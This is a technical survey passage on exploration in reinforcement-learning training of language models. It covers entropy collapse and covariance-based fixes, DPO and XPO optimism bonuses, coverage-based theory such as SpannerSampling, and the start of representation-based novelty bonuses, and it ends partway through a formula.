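In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, without an entropy term or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. Researchers call this early drop in entropy "entropy collapse".

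Within each run, one curve with two fitted coefficients described the relation between validation score R and entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Since e^H is the effective number of options, the score rises linearly as that number falls. At zero entropy, only one option is left and the score is b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling predictable from the early part of a run. The close fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the plateau, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will usually fit some smooth curve. The relation also applies only to runs without entropy control, and some models described below became more accurate while their entropy rose.

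The explanation for the drop is on firmer ground, since it follows from the derivative above. If an update changes each score by a small amount Δz, summing the effects over the vocabulary gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

Entropy falls when an update raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and it rises when the update favors unlikely ones. For example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325. Adding 0.1 to the likely token's score lowers the entropy to 0.306, while adding it to the unlikely token's score raises the entropy to 0.345. Policy-gradient updates change scores in line with the advantage, so entropy falls if likely tokens tend to be the successful ones. They usually are, because the tokens a competent base model gives high probability are mostly right. Cui and colleagues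 found that the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training. Success with an unlikely token raises entropy, but it happens less often.

The collapse harms calibration as well as exploration. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models with a more severe collapse have confidence that is a worse guide to whether they are right.

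Cui and colleagues report that plain entropy regularisation didn't solve the problem, and they intervene on the covariance instead. A few tokens have very high values. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. They give results for two Qwen2.5 models in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation page for their code in an open-source training library. A plain average of the seven mathematics scores listed there gives the following (the page's own averages differ from these by up to 1.3 points):

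| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in the GRPO run after GRPO's entropy had flattened out. The larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8 to 36.8. This is better evidence than the fitted curve that slowing the collapse helps, because it shows what happened when the researchers changed the training method.

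### Raising the upper clipping limit

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a smaller change called Clip-Higher (second row of the table). They noticed that the responses within some groups became nearly identical as training went on, and traced part of the problem to GRPO's clipping rule.

With the usual ε of 0.2, a token in a successful rollout earns no further reward once its ratio ρ passes 1.2. A token sampled at a probability of 0.01 therefore reaches the limit at 0.012. For a token sampled at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so training on a single batch of rollouts can push it to 0.999. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

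They solve this by using separate limits, 0.28 above and 0.2 below. The rare token can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch. These gains compound because the next batch starts from the new probability. Going from 1% to over 50% takes at least 22 batches with the old limit and at least 16 with the new one. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because widening it would let updates push unlikely tokens towards zero faster.

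Clipping matters only when training makes several updates on the same rollouts. At the first update, the current policy is the one that produced the rollouts, so every ratio is 1. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch. A run that makes only one update per batch never reaches either limit, so Clip-Higher would have no effect on it.

In the original experiments, adding Clip-Higher raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 36% to 38%. The complete recipe, which includes several other changes, raised it from 30% to 50%. Entropy stopped collapsing, and in later runs a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance, while very high entropy accompanied gibberish and repetition. Yu and colleagues also found that averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses let entropy and length grow unhealthily, because bad tokens in very long responses then carry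 too little weight. Rising entropy can therefore reflect either exploration or deteriorating text.

The higher limit doesn't prevent the loss of coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and compared it with the original model at 256 samples per question. The trained model gained coverage on the two small AIME sets and lost 1 to 8 points on three of the other four benchmarks, while AMC fell from 100% to 92.5%. On Minerva, pass@256 dropped from 63% to 55%. They didn't train a matching model with the old limit, which might have lost more.

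### Randomness in long responses

Errors accumulate over a response. Suppose that extra entropy adds a 1% chance, at each step, of a token that ruins the solution. The chance that a 1,000-token response escapes is 0.99^{1000}, or about 0.004%. With a 0.1% chance it is 37%. Reasoning models write much longer responses than that, and over 8,192 tokens even a 0.1% chance leaves only about 0.03% of responses intact. For half of them to survive, the chance per step has to be below about one in 12,000. (A model can notice some mistakes and correct them, so "harmful" here means a token it doesn't recover from.)

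This arithmetic may explain the results in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) for a baseline that adds an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.002. On Qwen2.5-32B, the best average over five mathematics benchmarks was 23.3% with the bonus and 48.6% without it, and the best AIME 2024 score was 3.75% with it and 28.5% without. On Qwen3-14B-Base, the averages were 50.4% with the bonus and 57.4% without. Performance collapsed even sooner with the bonus than under plain GRPO.

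The extra randomness appeared in the wrong places. The model more often produced irrelevant, low-probability words such as "cost" and "fine" in the middle of mathematical arguments. The word "wait", which often begins a useful check of earlier reasoning, sometimes appeared at steps with an entropy above 10. Entropy that high is equivalent to a uniform choice among more than 22,000 tokens, so "wait" appeared there more by chance than as the start of a check.

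Huang and colleagues tried only one coefficient, 0.002. Their experiment shows that this value can be far too large, but not that every entropy bonus fails, since a smaller coefficient might have been stable. It also shows how poorly a setting transfers between models, since the same coefficient lowered one model's score by 7 points and the other's by 25.

A method can also use entropy in the update without trying to increase it. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term based on each token's entropy to its advantage, so training gives more credit to tokens chosen when the model was uncertain. The method treats the entropy as a constant when calculating the gradient, so the term doesn't directly push the model to become more random. It also caps the term to preserve the update's original direction.

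This assumes that high entropy marks the tokens that matter, and the evidence conflicts. *Reasoning with Exploration* finds higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". Huang and colleagues found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly mathematical notation and formatting, like "sqrt" and line breaks. Words like "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the 1% with the lowest probability. The two findings can both hold, because words that steer the argument may have above-average entropy without being at the very top. In that case, a method that selects only the highest-entropy tokens would pick out other tokens instead.

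### Protecting rare but plausible tokens

Huang and colleagues' method, low-probability regularisation (Lp-Reg), aims to preserve words like "wait" and leave out those like "cost". It relies on the finding that, among tokens with a probability below 10%, the useful ones had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones at every stage of training.

The method first builds a proxy, which is a filtered copy of the policy's distribution. It sets a cutoff at 2% of the most likely token's probability, discards every token at or below the cutoff, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.018, so the method keeps "wait" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.001. When the probability is more spread out and the top token has only 0.3, the cutoff falls to 0.006 and the method keeps more alternatives.

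The training objective then subtracts a penalty, KL(π_proxy‖π), at sampled tokens that survived the filter, have a negative advantage, and have a probability among the lowest 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model). The penalty is limited to negative advantages because training on a failed rollout lowers the probability of every token in it, including a sensible "wait" that came before a mistake. With the KL divergence in this direction, the penalty grows without limit as the probability of a surviving token approaches zero, but the policy doesn't have to match the proxy exactly.

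The table gives each method's best average score with one training update per batch of rollouts. The "80/20" method trains on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.6 | 57.4 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 23.3 | 50.4 |
| 80/20 | 50.7 | 57.5 |
| Lp-Reg | 52.5 | 60.2 |

Lp-Reg also kept the larger model's training stable for 3,000 steps, which took 81,204 GPU-hours. Removing the noise filter made entropy explode and performance collapse. Applying the same penalty to the tokens with the highest entropy also failed, as entropy spiked and then collapsed.

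It is less clear why the method works. In the single-update runs, the proxy comes from the current policy, so the penalty as written simplifies to −log S, where S is the total probability of the surviving tokens. Reducing this penalty raises each surviving token's score in proportion to its probability, so the score of a "wait" at 3% rises a thirtieth as much as that of a top token at 90%. The penalty mostly shrinks the tail of discarded tokens. Exploratory words remained more frequent than under GRPO, but this may be due more to the removal of noise than to direct protection.

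With several updates per batch, the proxy comes from the older policy that produced the rollouts, and the penalty does resist a fall in a surviving token's probability. Yet Lp-Reg had no advantage in this setting. It scored 50.6% on the 32-billion-parameter model, behind 80/20 and Clip-Higher at 51.5%, and 57.1% on the smaller one, behind KL-Cov at 57.3%. All the scores are also the best from an entire run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. None measures success over hundreds of attempts, so they provide little evidence about coverage.

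### Varied tokens, similar answers

Token entropy is an average over every choice in a response, and most choices have little effect on the result. A model that is split between "so" and "thus" in every sentence has high token entropy but may still reach the same answer every time. An even choice between two proof strategies can decide the result, but if it occurs once in a 5,000-token response, it adds only about 0.0001 to the average.

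Wu and colleagues therefore also measured answer entropy. They sampled 32 responses to each question, extracted the final answers, and computed the entropy from how often each answer occurred.

| Model | Accuracy, before / after | Token entropy, before / after | Answer entropy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% / 65.4% | 0.44 / 0.52 | 1.30 / 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% / 61.3% | 0.18 / 0.29 | 1.61 / 0.61 |
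| AceReason-7B | 69.2% / 75.2% | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% / 74.7% | 0.37 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.54 |

After training, ProRL and DAPO-32B had more varied tokens but less varied answers. ProRL went from about 3.7 effective answers per question to 1.9, and DAPO-32B from 5.0 to 1.8. The other two models, which share a starting model, became less varied on both measures. Of these two, Skywork has lower token entropy but higher answer entropy.

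Response length explains part of the ProRL result. The average response shrank from 10,422 tokens to 6,479. The total entropy of a response, roughly the average entropy per token multiplied by the length, therefore fell by about a quarter, even though each token became less predictable. Shorter responses can't explain the DAPO-32B result, because that model's responses became more than three times as long.

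These questions have one correct answer, so a model that gives it more often will have lower answer entropy, which isn't a fault in itself. Lower entropy does harm when the policy settles on a wrong answer, and averages don't show those cases. ProRL used measures to keep entropy up and ended with higher entropy than it started with, but it still lost more questions than it gained. Trainers monitoring only token entropy would not have seen this loss.

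An entropy term can slow the loss of rare responses, but it doesn't favor correct ones over incorrect ones. Suppose a solution depends on three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%, so the policy finds it once in a million attempts. If ordinary training cuts each step to 0.1%, the rate falls to one in a billion. An entropy term that keeps each step at 1% prevents that drop, but GRPO will still almost certainly never sample the solution. If the term tripled each probability, the rate would rise to 27 in a million, which is still too low, and the term would also make wrong steps more likely throughout the response.

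## Optimism bonuses in training from preferences

An entropy term keeps spreading probability over unlikely tokens, including ones that have already led to many failures. It would be more efficient to try an unfamiliar response and drop it if it does badly. Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts as if each uncertain option were as good as the evidence allows, then uses feedback to correct its estimate.

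Suppose response A has earned an average reward of 0.60 over 100 trials and response B an average of 0.50 over 4, and the margin of error after n trials is 1/√n. A could plausibly be worth as much as 0.70 and B as much as 1.00, so an optimistic learner tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its upper estimate falls to A's 0.70 after 25 trials, and the learner goes back to A.

Such counts don't work for a language model, because it hardly ever writes the same long response twice. The methods below build optimism into the training loss instead. Most of this work concerns training from preferences, where a person or another model picks the better of two responses. Like a verifier, these judges can't evaluate a response that the policy never produces.

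### The DPO loss

The usual model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each response a hidden reward r and assumes that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the rewards differ by 1, the annotator prefers the better response 73% of the time.

The older approach fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does both in one step. It starts from the ideal policy derived earlier, π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^{r(y)/β}/Z, where π_ref is the reference model (here the base model). Solving for the reward gives

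$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Z is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Any policy π therefore implies a probability for every comparison, and DPO chooses the policy that makes the observed comparisons most likely. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

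$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

As before, a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model.

In each round of online DPO, the policy writes two new responses, an annotator labels them, and the trainer refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration, because new kinds of response turn up only by chance. They prove that it can fail even with only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model with which online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable score for ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls. That is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.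 This happens because the reference model hardly ever produces the better response, so no comparison includes it. GRPO's silent groups have the same cause.

### The term that XPO adds

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) changes the loss by one term:

$$L_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

Each ỹ is a response sampled from the reference model. Training minimises the loss, so the new term lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference model.

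It isn't obvious why this counts as optimism. Write V for β log Z, which is the highest score (reward minus KL penalty) that any policy could reach on the prompt. Rearranging the formula for the reward gives

$$V = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

for every response y. Putting a candidate policy π in place of π* and averaging over the reference model's responses gives the V that the candidate implies. The average reward of those responses doesn't depend on the candidate, and neither does π_ref. The only part that does is −β times the average of log π(ỹ). Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the one that promises the most is therefore the one that gives the reference model's own responses the least probability. If the promise is false, the next labels will show it.

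Up to a constant, the average of log π(ỹ) is also the negative of the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, KL(π_ref‖π). The new term therefore rewards the policy for moving away from the reference, while β penalizes it for doing so, and α sets the balance. The term doesn't favor any particular direction, so it rewards a new proof and a page of gibberish equally until the labels distinguish them.

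If there are only two possible responses, all the probability taken from the common one goes to the other, but in language it is spread over a vast number of responses. Suppose typical responses fall from 90% of the total probability to 45%, and the softmax distributes the difference among the other responses in proportion to their existing probabilities. Each of those becomes 5.5 times as likely. A one-in-a-million solution then appears about once in 180,000 samples, which is still far too rare to find. XPO's promise of efficient exploration therefore depends on policies having shared structure, so that the learner can infer something about many unusual responses from a label on one.

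XPO also changes how the pairs are sampled, drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can stop the method from exploring when β is small, even if the reference model has good coverage.

### XPO's guarantee and first test

After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found falls short of the ideal one by at most a constant times

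$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

Here R_max is the range of the rewards, Π is the set of policies that training can reach, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. Halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many rounds. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the exponential factor, so raising R_max from 1 to 3 multiplies it by about 3,000. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model, where a very large difference in reward makes the outcome nearly certain and each label uninformative.

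The coverability, C(Π), measures how well a single distribution can cover every policy in Π. It is the largest factor by which any policy's probability for any response exceeds that of the best covering distribution. If there are only two possible responses, a distribution that gives each a probability of 1/2 covers every policy to within a factor of 2, even if the reference model gives one of them a probability of one in a billion. Using coverability is the main advance over earlier guarantees, which depended on how well the reference model covers the other policies.

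The hardest assumption to meet in practice is a supply of fresh labels. Each round needs a new comparison that includes a response sampled from the current policy, which a fixed dataset can't provide. The annotator's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model even on unfamiliar responses, where a learned reward model is most likely to err. Π must also contain the ideal policy, no policy in Π may differ from the reference by more than a factor of e^{V_max/β} on any response, and the trainer must find the exact minimum of the loss in each round. Gradient descent may not find that minimum, because the added term makes the loss non-convex.

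Xie and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Another model provided the preferences. They ran three large rounds instead of many small ones.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 30.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 | 28.7 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 | 29.5 |
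| DPO with four times as many responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 | 29.5 |

The first two columns are chat benchmarks, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. XPO beats DPO by 2.0 and 2.3 points on the chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can move those scores by 3 to 4 points, so the result is compatible with either a modest benefit or none. None of these scores measures which problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

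### The coverage coefficient

If a base model gives the best response y* to a question a probability of π_base(y*|x), it needs 1/π_base(y*|x) samples on average to produce it. Averaging over questions gives a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage, and the hardest questions dominate the average. For example, if the model gives y* a probability of one half on 99% of questions and one in a million on the other 1%, the coefficient is about 10,000.

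Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use coverage to compare two ways of improving a model without outside feedback. In their theory, the reward is the log-probability that the base model gives to a response, and the aim, which they call sharpening, is a model that reliably produces the base model's most likely response. One approach draws many responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on those. The other uses the log-probability as a reward for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the filtered responses works if coverage is good, and in the worst case no method limited to a fixed number of samples per prompt does essentially better. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration, as in XPO, can work without good coverage.

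Exploiting a model's structure can take far fewer samples than waiting for the best response to appear. In a linear softmax model, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. Suppose a response is a string of 100 binary digits, which are its features, and the model writes a 1 with probability 0.6 at each position. The most likely response is all ones, but its probability is 0.6^{100}, so a trainer who waits for it to appear needs about 1.5 × 10^{22} samples, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the string. A learner that exploits the linear structure needs only about a hundred sampled strings with their log-probabilities to solve for the weights and find that every digit should be 1. In general, active exploration in a linear softmax family needs a number of samples polynomial in the number of features.

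(Greedy decoding would find the all-ones string at once, but only because the digits are independent. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that finding a language model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case.)

Imitation works better than this comparison suggests when it is repeated. The best of 64 sampled strings has about 71 ones instead of the usual 60, so a model that imitates such strings starts the next round with more ones and can reach the all-ones string in several rounds. This works because the reward rises with every additional 1. A verifier that accepts only the all-ones string gives no reward for partial progress. The exploring learner then loses its advantage too, because the reward is no longer a weighted sum of the digits. A final-answer check on a hard mathematics problem is much more like that verifier.

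### Bonuses that cancel out or point backwards

At about the same time as XPO, Cen and colleagues proposed a similar bonus in VPO, and Zhang and colleagues proposed one in SELM. Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind such bonuses doesn't produce optimism.

They begin with a condition that any optimistic bonus should meet. The bonus exerts some upward or downward push on the probability of each response. This push should be more favourable to responses that past policies rarely sampled:

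$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y)}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{bonus}}}{\partial \pi(y)}\right) < 0$$

Here π_s is the mixture of policies that produced the data so far. Nobody can compute it, so Li and colleagues use the reference model instead.

The formula they criticise rewards a reward model for making the best attainable score high, where the score is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. That score equals β log E[e^{r/β}], averaged over the reference model's responses. Substituting r = β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO, turns it into

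$$\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log 1 = 0$$

so the bonus vanishes and what remains is ordinary DPO. This makes sense, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of the rewards. A reward model can earn the bonus by adding 5 to every reward, which changes no preference and no policy.

The bonus does harm when other measures of distance replace the usual KL penalty. Under the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), it becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses, which is XPO's term with the sign reversed. This average is greatest when the policy equals the reference, so the bonus pulls the policy back toward it.

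The criticism doesn't apply to XPO, despite the paper's framing. XPO's derivation measures the attainable score relative to the reward of the reference model's own responses, which sets the reward level that comparisons leave undetermined. SELM subtracts the reward of a reference response for the same purpose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the losses used in practice still work, and show that XPO's loss fits into their framework. They object that the fixes in these losses don't carry over to other divergences.

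Their correction, the General Exploratory Bonus, makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model as well, which offsets the pull towards it. In its simplest form, under the usual KL penalty, the bonus is the average of a decreasing function u of the policy's probability π over the reference model's responses. They try u = 2 − π, u = 1/π and a third function based on the inverse hyperbolic tangent, while XPO corresponds to u = 1 − log π. All of these lower the probability of typical responses rather than directly raising that of rare ones, so the arithmetic about thinly spread probability applies to them too. XPO's theorem also bounds the number of labels, but meeting the condition gives no such bound.

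The formulas can't work as written for long texts. A 300-token response might have a probability of 10^{−40}, which would make 2 − π almost exactly 2 and 1/π equal to 10^{40}. The code presumably uses a length-normalised probability, but the paper's formulas don't include one.

The main experiments trained two models for three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat the untrained one.

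| Method, usual KL penalty | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The uncorrected bonus scored exactly the same as DPO under the usual KL penalty, as expected from the cancellation. With the two other divergences, it scored worse than DPO in three of four cases.

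Li and colleagues repeated the runs for DPO and their own method five times. Their method's average gain over DPO was 2 to 3 points on Mistral and 1 to 1.7 on Llama, and across all the divergences 13 of 18 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. They didn't repeat the runs for XPO, so the differences between it and their method could easily be noise. They also chose the best of several values for the bonus strength, a setting that plain DPO doesn't have.

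Exploration probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The share of distinct two-word sequences in the sampled responses was almost the same with the bonus (0.269 to 0.274) as with DPO (0.270). In practice the bonus also applies only to rejected responses, and DPO already lowers the probability of those. When Li and colleagues applied the first version to all responses on Mistral, its lead over DPO under the usual KL penalty fell from 2.6 points to 1.4.

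A mathematics experiment bears more directly on coverage. It started with 17,000 problems, removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve in two attempts, and trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong response. Average pass@16 on three benchmarks was 56.9% with DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% with the bonus. On AIME 2025, the bonus raised pass@16 from 23.2% to as much as 29.5%. This is a substantial gain over DPO, but the paper gives no score for the untrained model, so the bonus may have preserved coverage that DPO lost instead of adding any. The filter is also mild, since a problem that the model solves 30% of the time would stay in the training set about half the time.

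The bonus succeeds most clearly on a toy problem with 1,000 possible actions, where the reference policy rarely takes the best one. DPO settled on an inferior action, while all three versions of the bonus found the best one within 5,000 steps of 64 samples each. That is an average of 320 samples per action, and it would be infeasible to sample every possible response to a prompt that many times.

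### Labels and computation

A method can need very few labels and still be impossible to run, because deciding which labels to request can take too much computation. Similarly, a chess student might need only one piece of advice from a grandmaster but have to study a million positions to find the one worth asking about.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count computation and reward queries separately. In their sampling-oracle model, the learner can get a response only by sampling from a language model, and each sample counts as one unit of computation. The learner can then query the reward for any response it has seen. In the "weak" version it can sample only from the base model, and in the "strong" version it can sample from any policy in the class.

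The policies are linear softmax models built on the base model:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big)$$

where φ is a list of d features of the response and θ gives their weights. This roughly describes training only the last layer of a network. They measure coverage by the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses, a worst-case relative of the average defined above. If π* always gives the best response, the ratio is simply 1/π_ref(y*|x) on the hardest prompt. It can't exceed e^{R_max/β}, because the ideal policy never raises a response by more than that.

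Their lower bound applies even to the strong version and to a single prompt. Unless the learner pays for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs is at least of the order of

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C_{\text{cov}}\big\}$$

for rewards with a range of 1. The proof hides one good response that the base model rarely writes. The learner can guess the weights θ that would make it likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. Or it can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C_cov attempts. No choice of loss or bonus avoids both.

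For a one-in-a-million solution and β = 0.05, the coverage coefficient is about a million, and the straightforward search takes about that many samples. The proven minimum is lower, around 22,000 samples ignoring constant factors, because the middle term caps it.

| Method | Labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Grows with the coverage coefficient | About the same as the labels |
| XPO | Polynomial in the number of features | No polynomial-time version in the worst case |
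| SpannerSampling | Polynomial in the number of features | Polynomial in the coverage coefficient and the labels |

The entry for XPO follows from another of Foster and colleagues' theorems. The theorem covers every method that obtains rewards only for responses sampled from policies in the class, as happens when a trainer modifies the loss and then samples from the resulting policy. Assuming that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, no such method can both run in polynomial time and need few labels. In the proof, each response stands for a clause of a puzzle, and a policy gives useful responses a noticeable probability only if its weights nearly solve the puzzle. This is a worst case, and real prompts may be much easier.

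Saving labels matters most when labelling a response takes more time or money than generating it, as with human judgements or slow proof checkers. In RLVR on mathematics, generating solutions takes nearly all the time, so a method that cuts a million answer checks to a thousand but still generates a million solutions saves very little. For the unsolved questions in an RLVR run, computation therefore matters more than the number of labels, and the theory ties the computation needed to the base model's coverage. The bound assumes that every response is sampled from the model itself, so it doesn't apply to a learner that receives a solution from another source.

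### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of labels small and accepts that computation must grow with the coverage coefficient.

The algorithm's first phase assembles a small set of informative pairs, called a spanner. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the base model and computes the difference v between the feature lists of each pair. A matrix Σ records the differences for pairs it has already labeled, and the quantity √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is large when v points in a direction that those differences cover poorly. (Elliptical bonuses add a similar quantity to the reward.) When this quantity exceeds a threshold ν for a pair, the algorithm obtains reward labels for both responses, adds the pair to the spanner and goes on to the next prompt. It discards all other pairs without labeling them.

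The threshold limits the number of labels, even if the algorithm draws a billion samples in search of a rare direction. If each v has length 1 and the directions are at right angles, the quantity falls to about 1/√k after k labelled pairs in the same direction. With ν = 0.1, the algorithm stops requesting labels after about 100 pairs per direction, or 1,000 pairs for ten features.

The second phase repeats the following steps:

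1. Fit the weights θ to all the rewards so far by least squares.
2. Draw a comparison response from the base model.
3. Estimate how much better any other response would be, and set the estimate to zero if the spanner doesn't cover that pair.
4. Draw candidates from the base model, and accept each with a probability proportional to e^{estimate/β}, until one passes.
5. Pay for rewards on the accepted response and the comparison response, and add them to the data.

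Step 3 is cautious instead of optimistic, since it gives no credit to a response just because it might be good. It also keeps the number of candidates needed in step 4 manageable. With an unreliable estimate, step 4 could have to raise some response's probability enormously, which would take many candidates, whereas with the truncated estimate it usually needs only about C_cov.

The algorithm outputs a randomly chosen policy from the second phase. As in step 4, this policy needs up to about C_cov samples from the base model to produce a single answer. For a one-in-a-million solution, every request would require about a million samples, unless someone trained a separate model to imitate the accepted answers.

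The bounds are also too large to be practical. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a problem with ten features, and with β and the permitted error both at 0.1, would require 10,000 labels and 10 billion times the coverage coefficient in samples. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce these polynomial factors.

### Coverage one token at a time

The coverage coefficient for whole responses can be huge even when no single step is hard. If the ideal policy gives each of 20 tokens twice the probability that the base model does, the ratio for the whole response is 2^{20}, or about a million, but the largest ratio for any one token is 2. Foster and colleagues call this largest per-token ratio token-level coverage, and give a second algorithm whose computation depends on it rather than on the coefficient for whole responses.

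The algorithm works backwards from the last token. At each position it restarts the model from chosen prefixes, samples continuations, and learns which next tokens lead to higher reward, using what it has already learned about later positions. As before, it keeps a small set of informative prefixes and needs rewards only for whole responses. An "action" can also be a longer unit, such as a lemma in a proof.

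The exponential saving requires the ideal policy to be a linear softmax at every token, which doesn't follow from the rewards being linear in the features. When this condition holds, the features let the algorithm apply what it learns at one prefix to others it never visits. The bound also has much worse polynomial factors than SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. If a response is rare because of one unlikely token, as with an idea that the base model produces once in a million attempts, token-level coverage is as bad as coverage of the whole response, and restarting from prefixes saves nothing.

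## Novelty bonuses: rewarding unusual reasoning and rare answers

Optimism terms such as XPO's lower the probability of typical responses but don't control which responses replace them. A novelty bonus scores each sampled response by how much it differs from others and adds that score to the training signal. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so researchers measure the difference using the model's internal activations, the final answers, or the distance from a teacher's solutions.

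### Turning a response into a vector

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) use the model's activations to measure novelty. At every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the prediction of the next token. Passages with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states even if their wording differs.

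The method, RepExp, averages the last-layer hidden states over all tokens in a response to get a single vector φ. A random projection then shortens the vectors, to 512 numbers in the first experiments, while roughly preserving the distances between them. RepExp then subtracts the average vector of all responses to the same question, so that φ describes only how a response differs from the rest. Averaging over tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the hidden state of the last or second-to-last token alone.

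### The elliptical bonus

The method keeps a record of past vectors in a matrix, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix I and grows with every response:

$$\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_{j}\varphi_j\varphi_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{bonus}(\varphi) = \sqrt{\varphi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\varphi}$$

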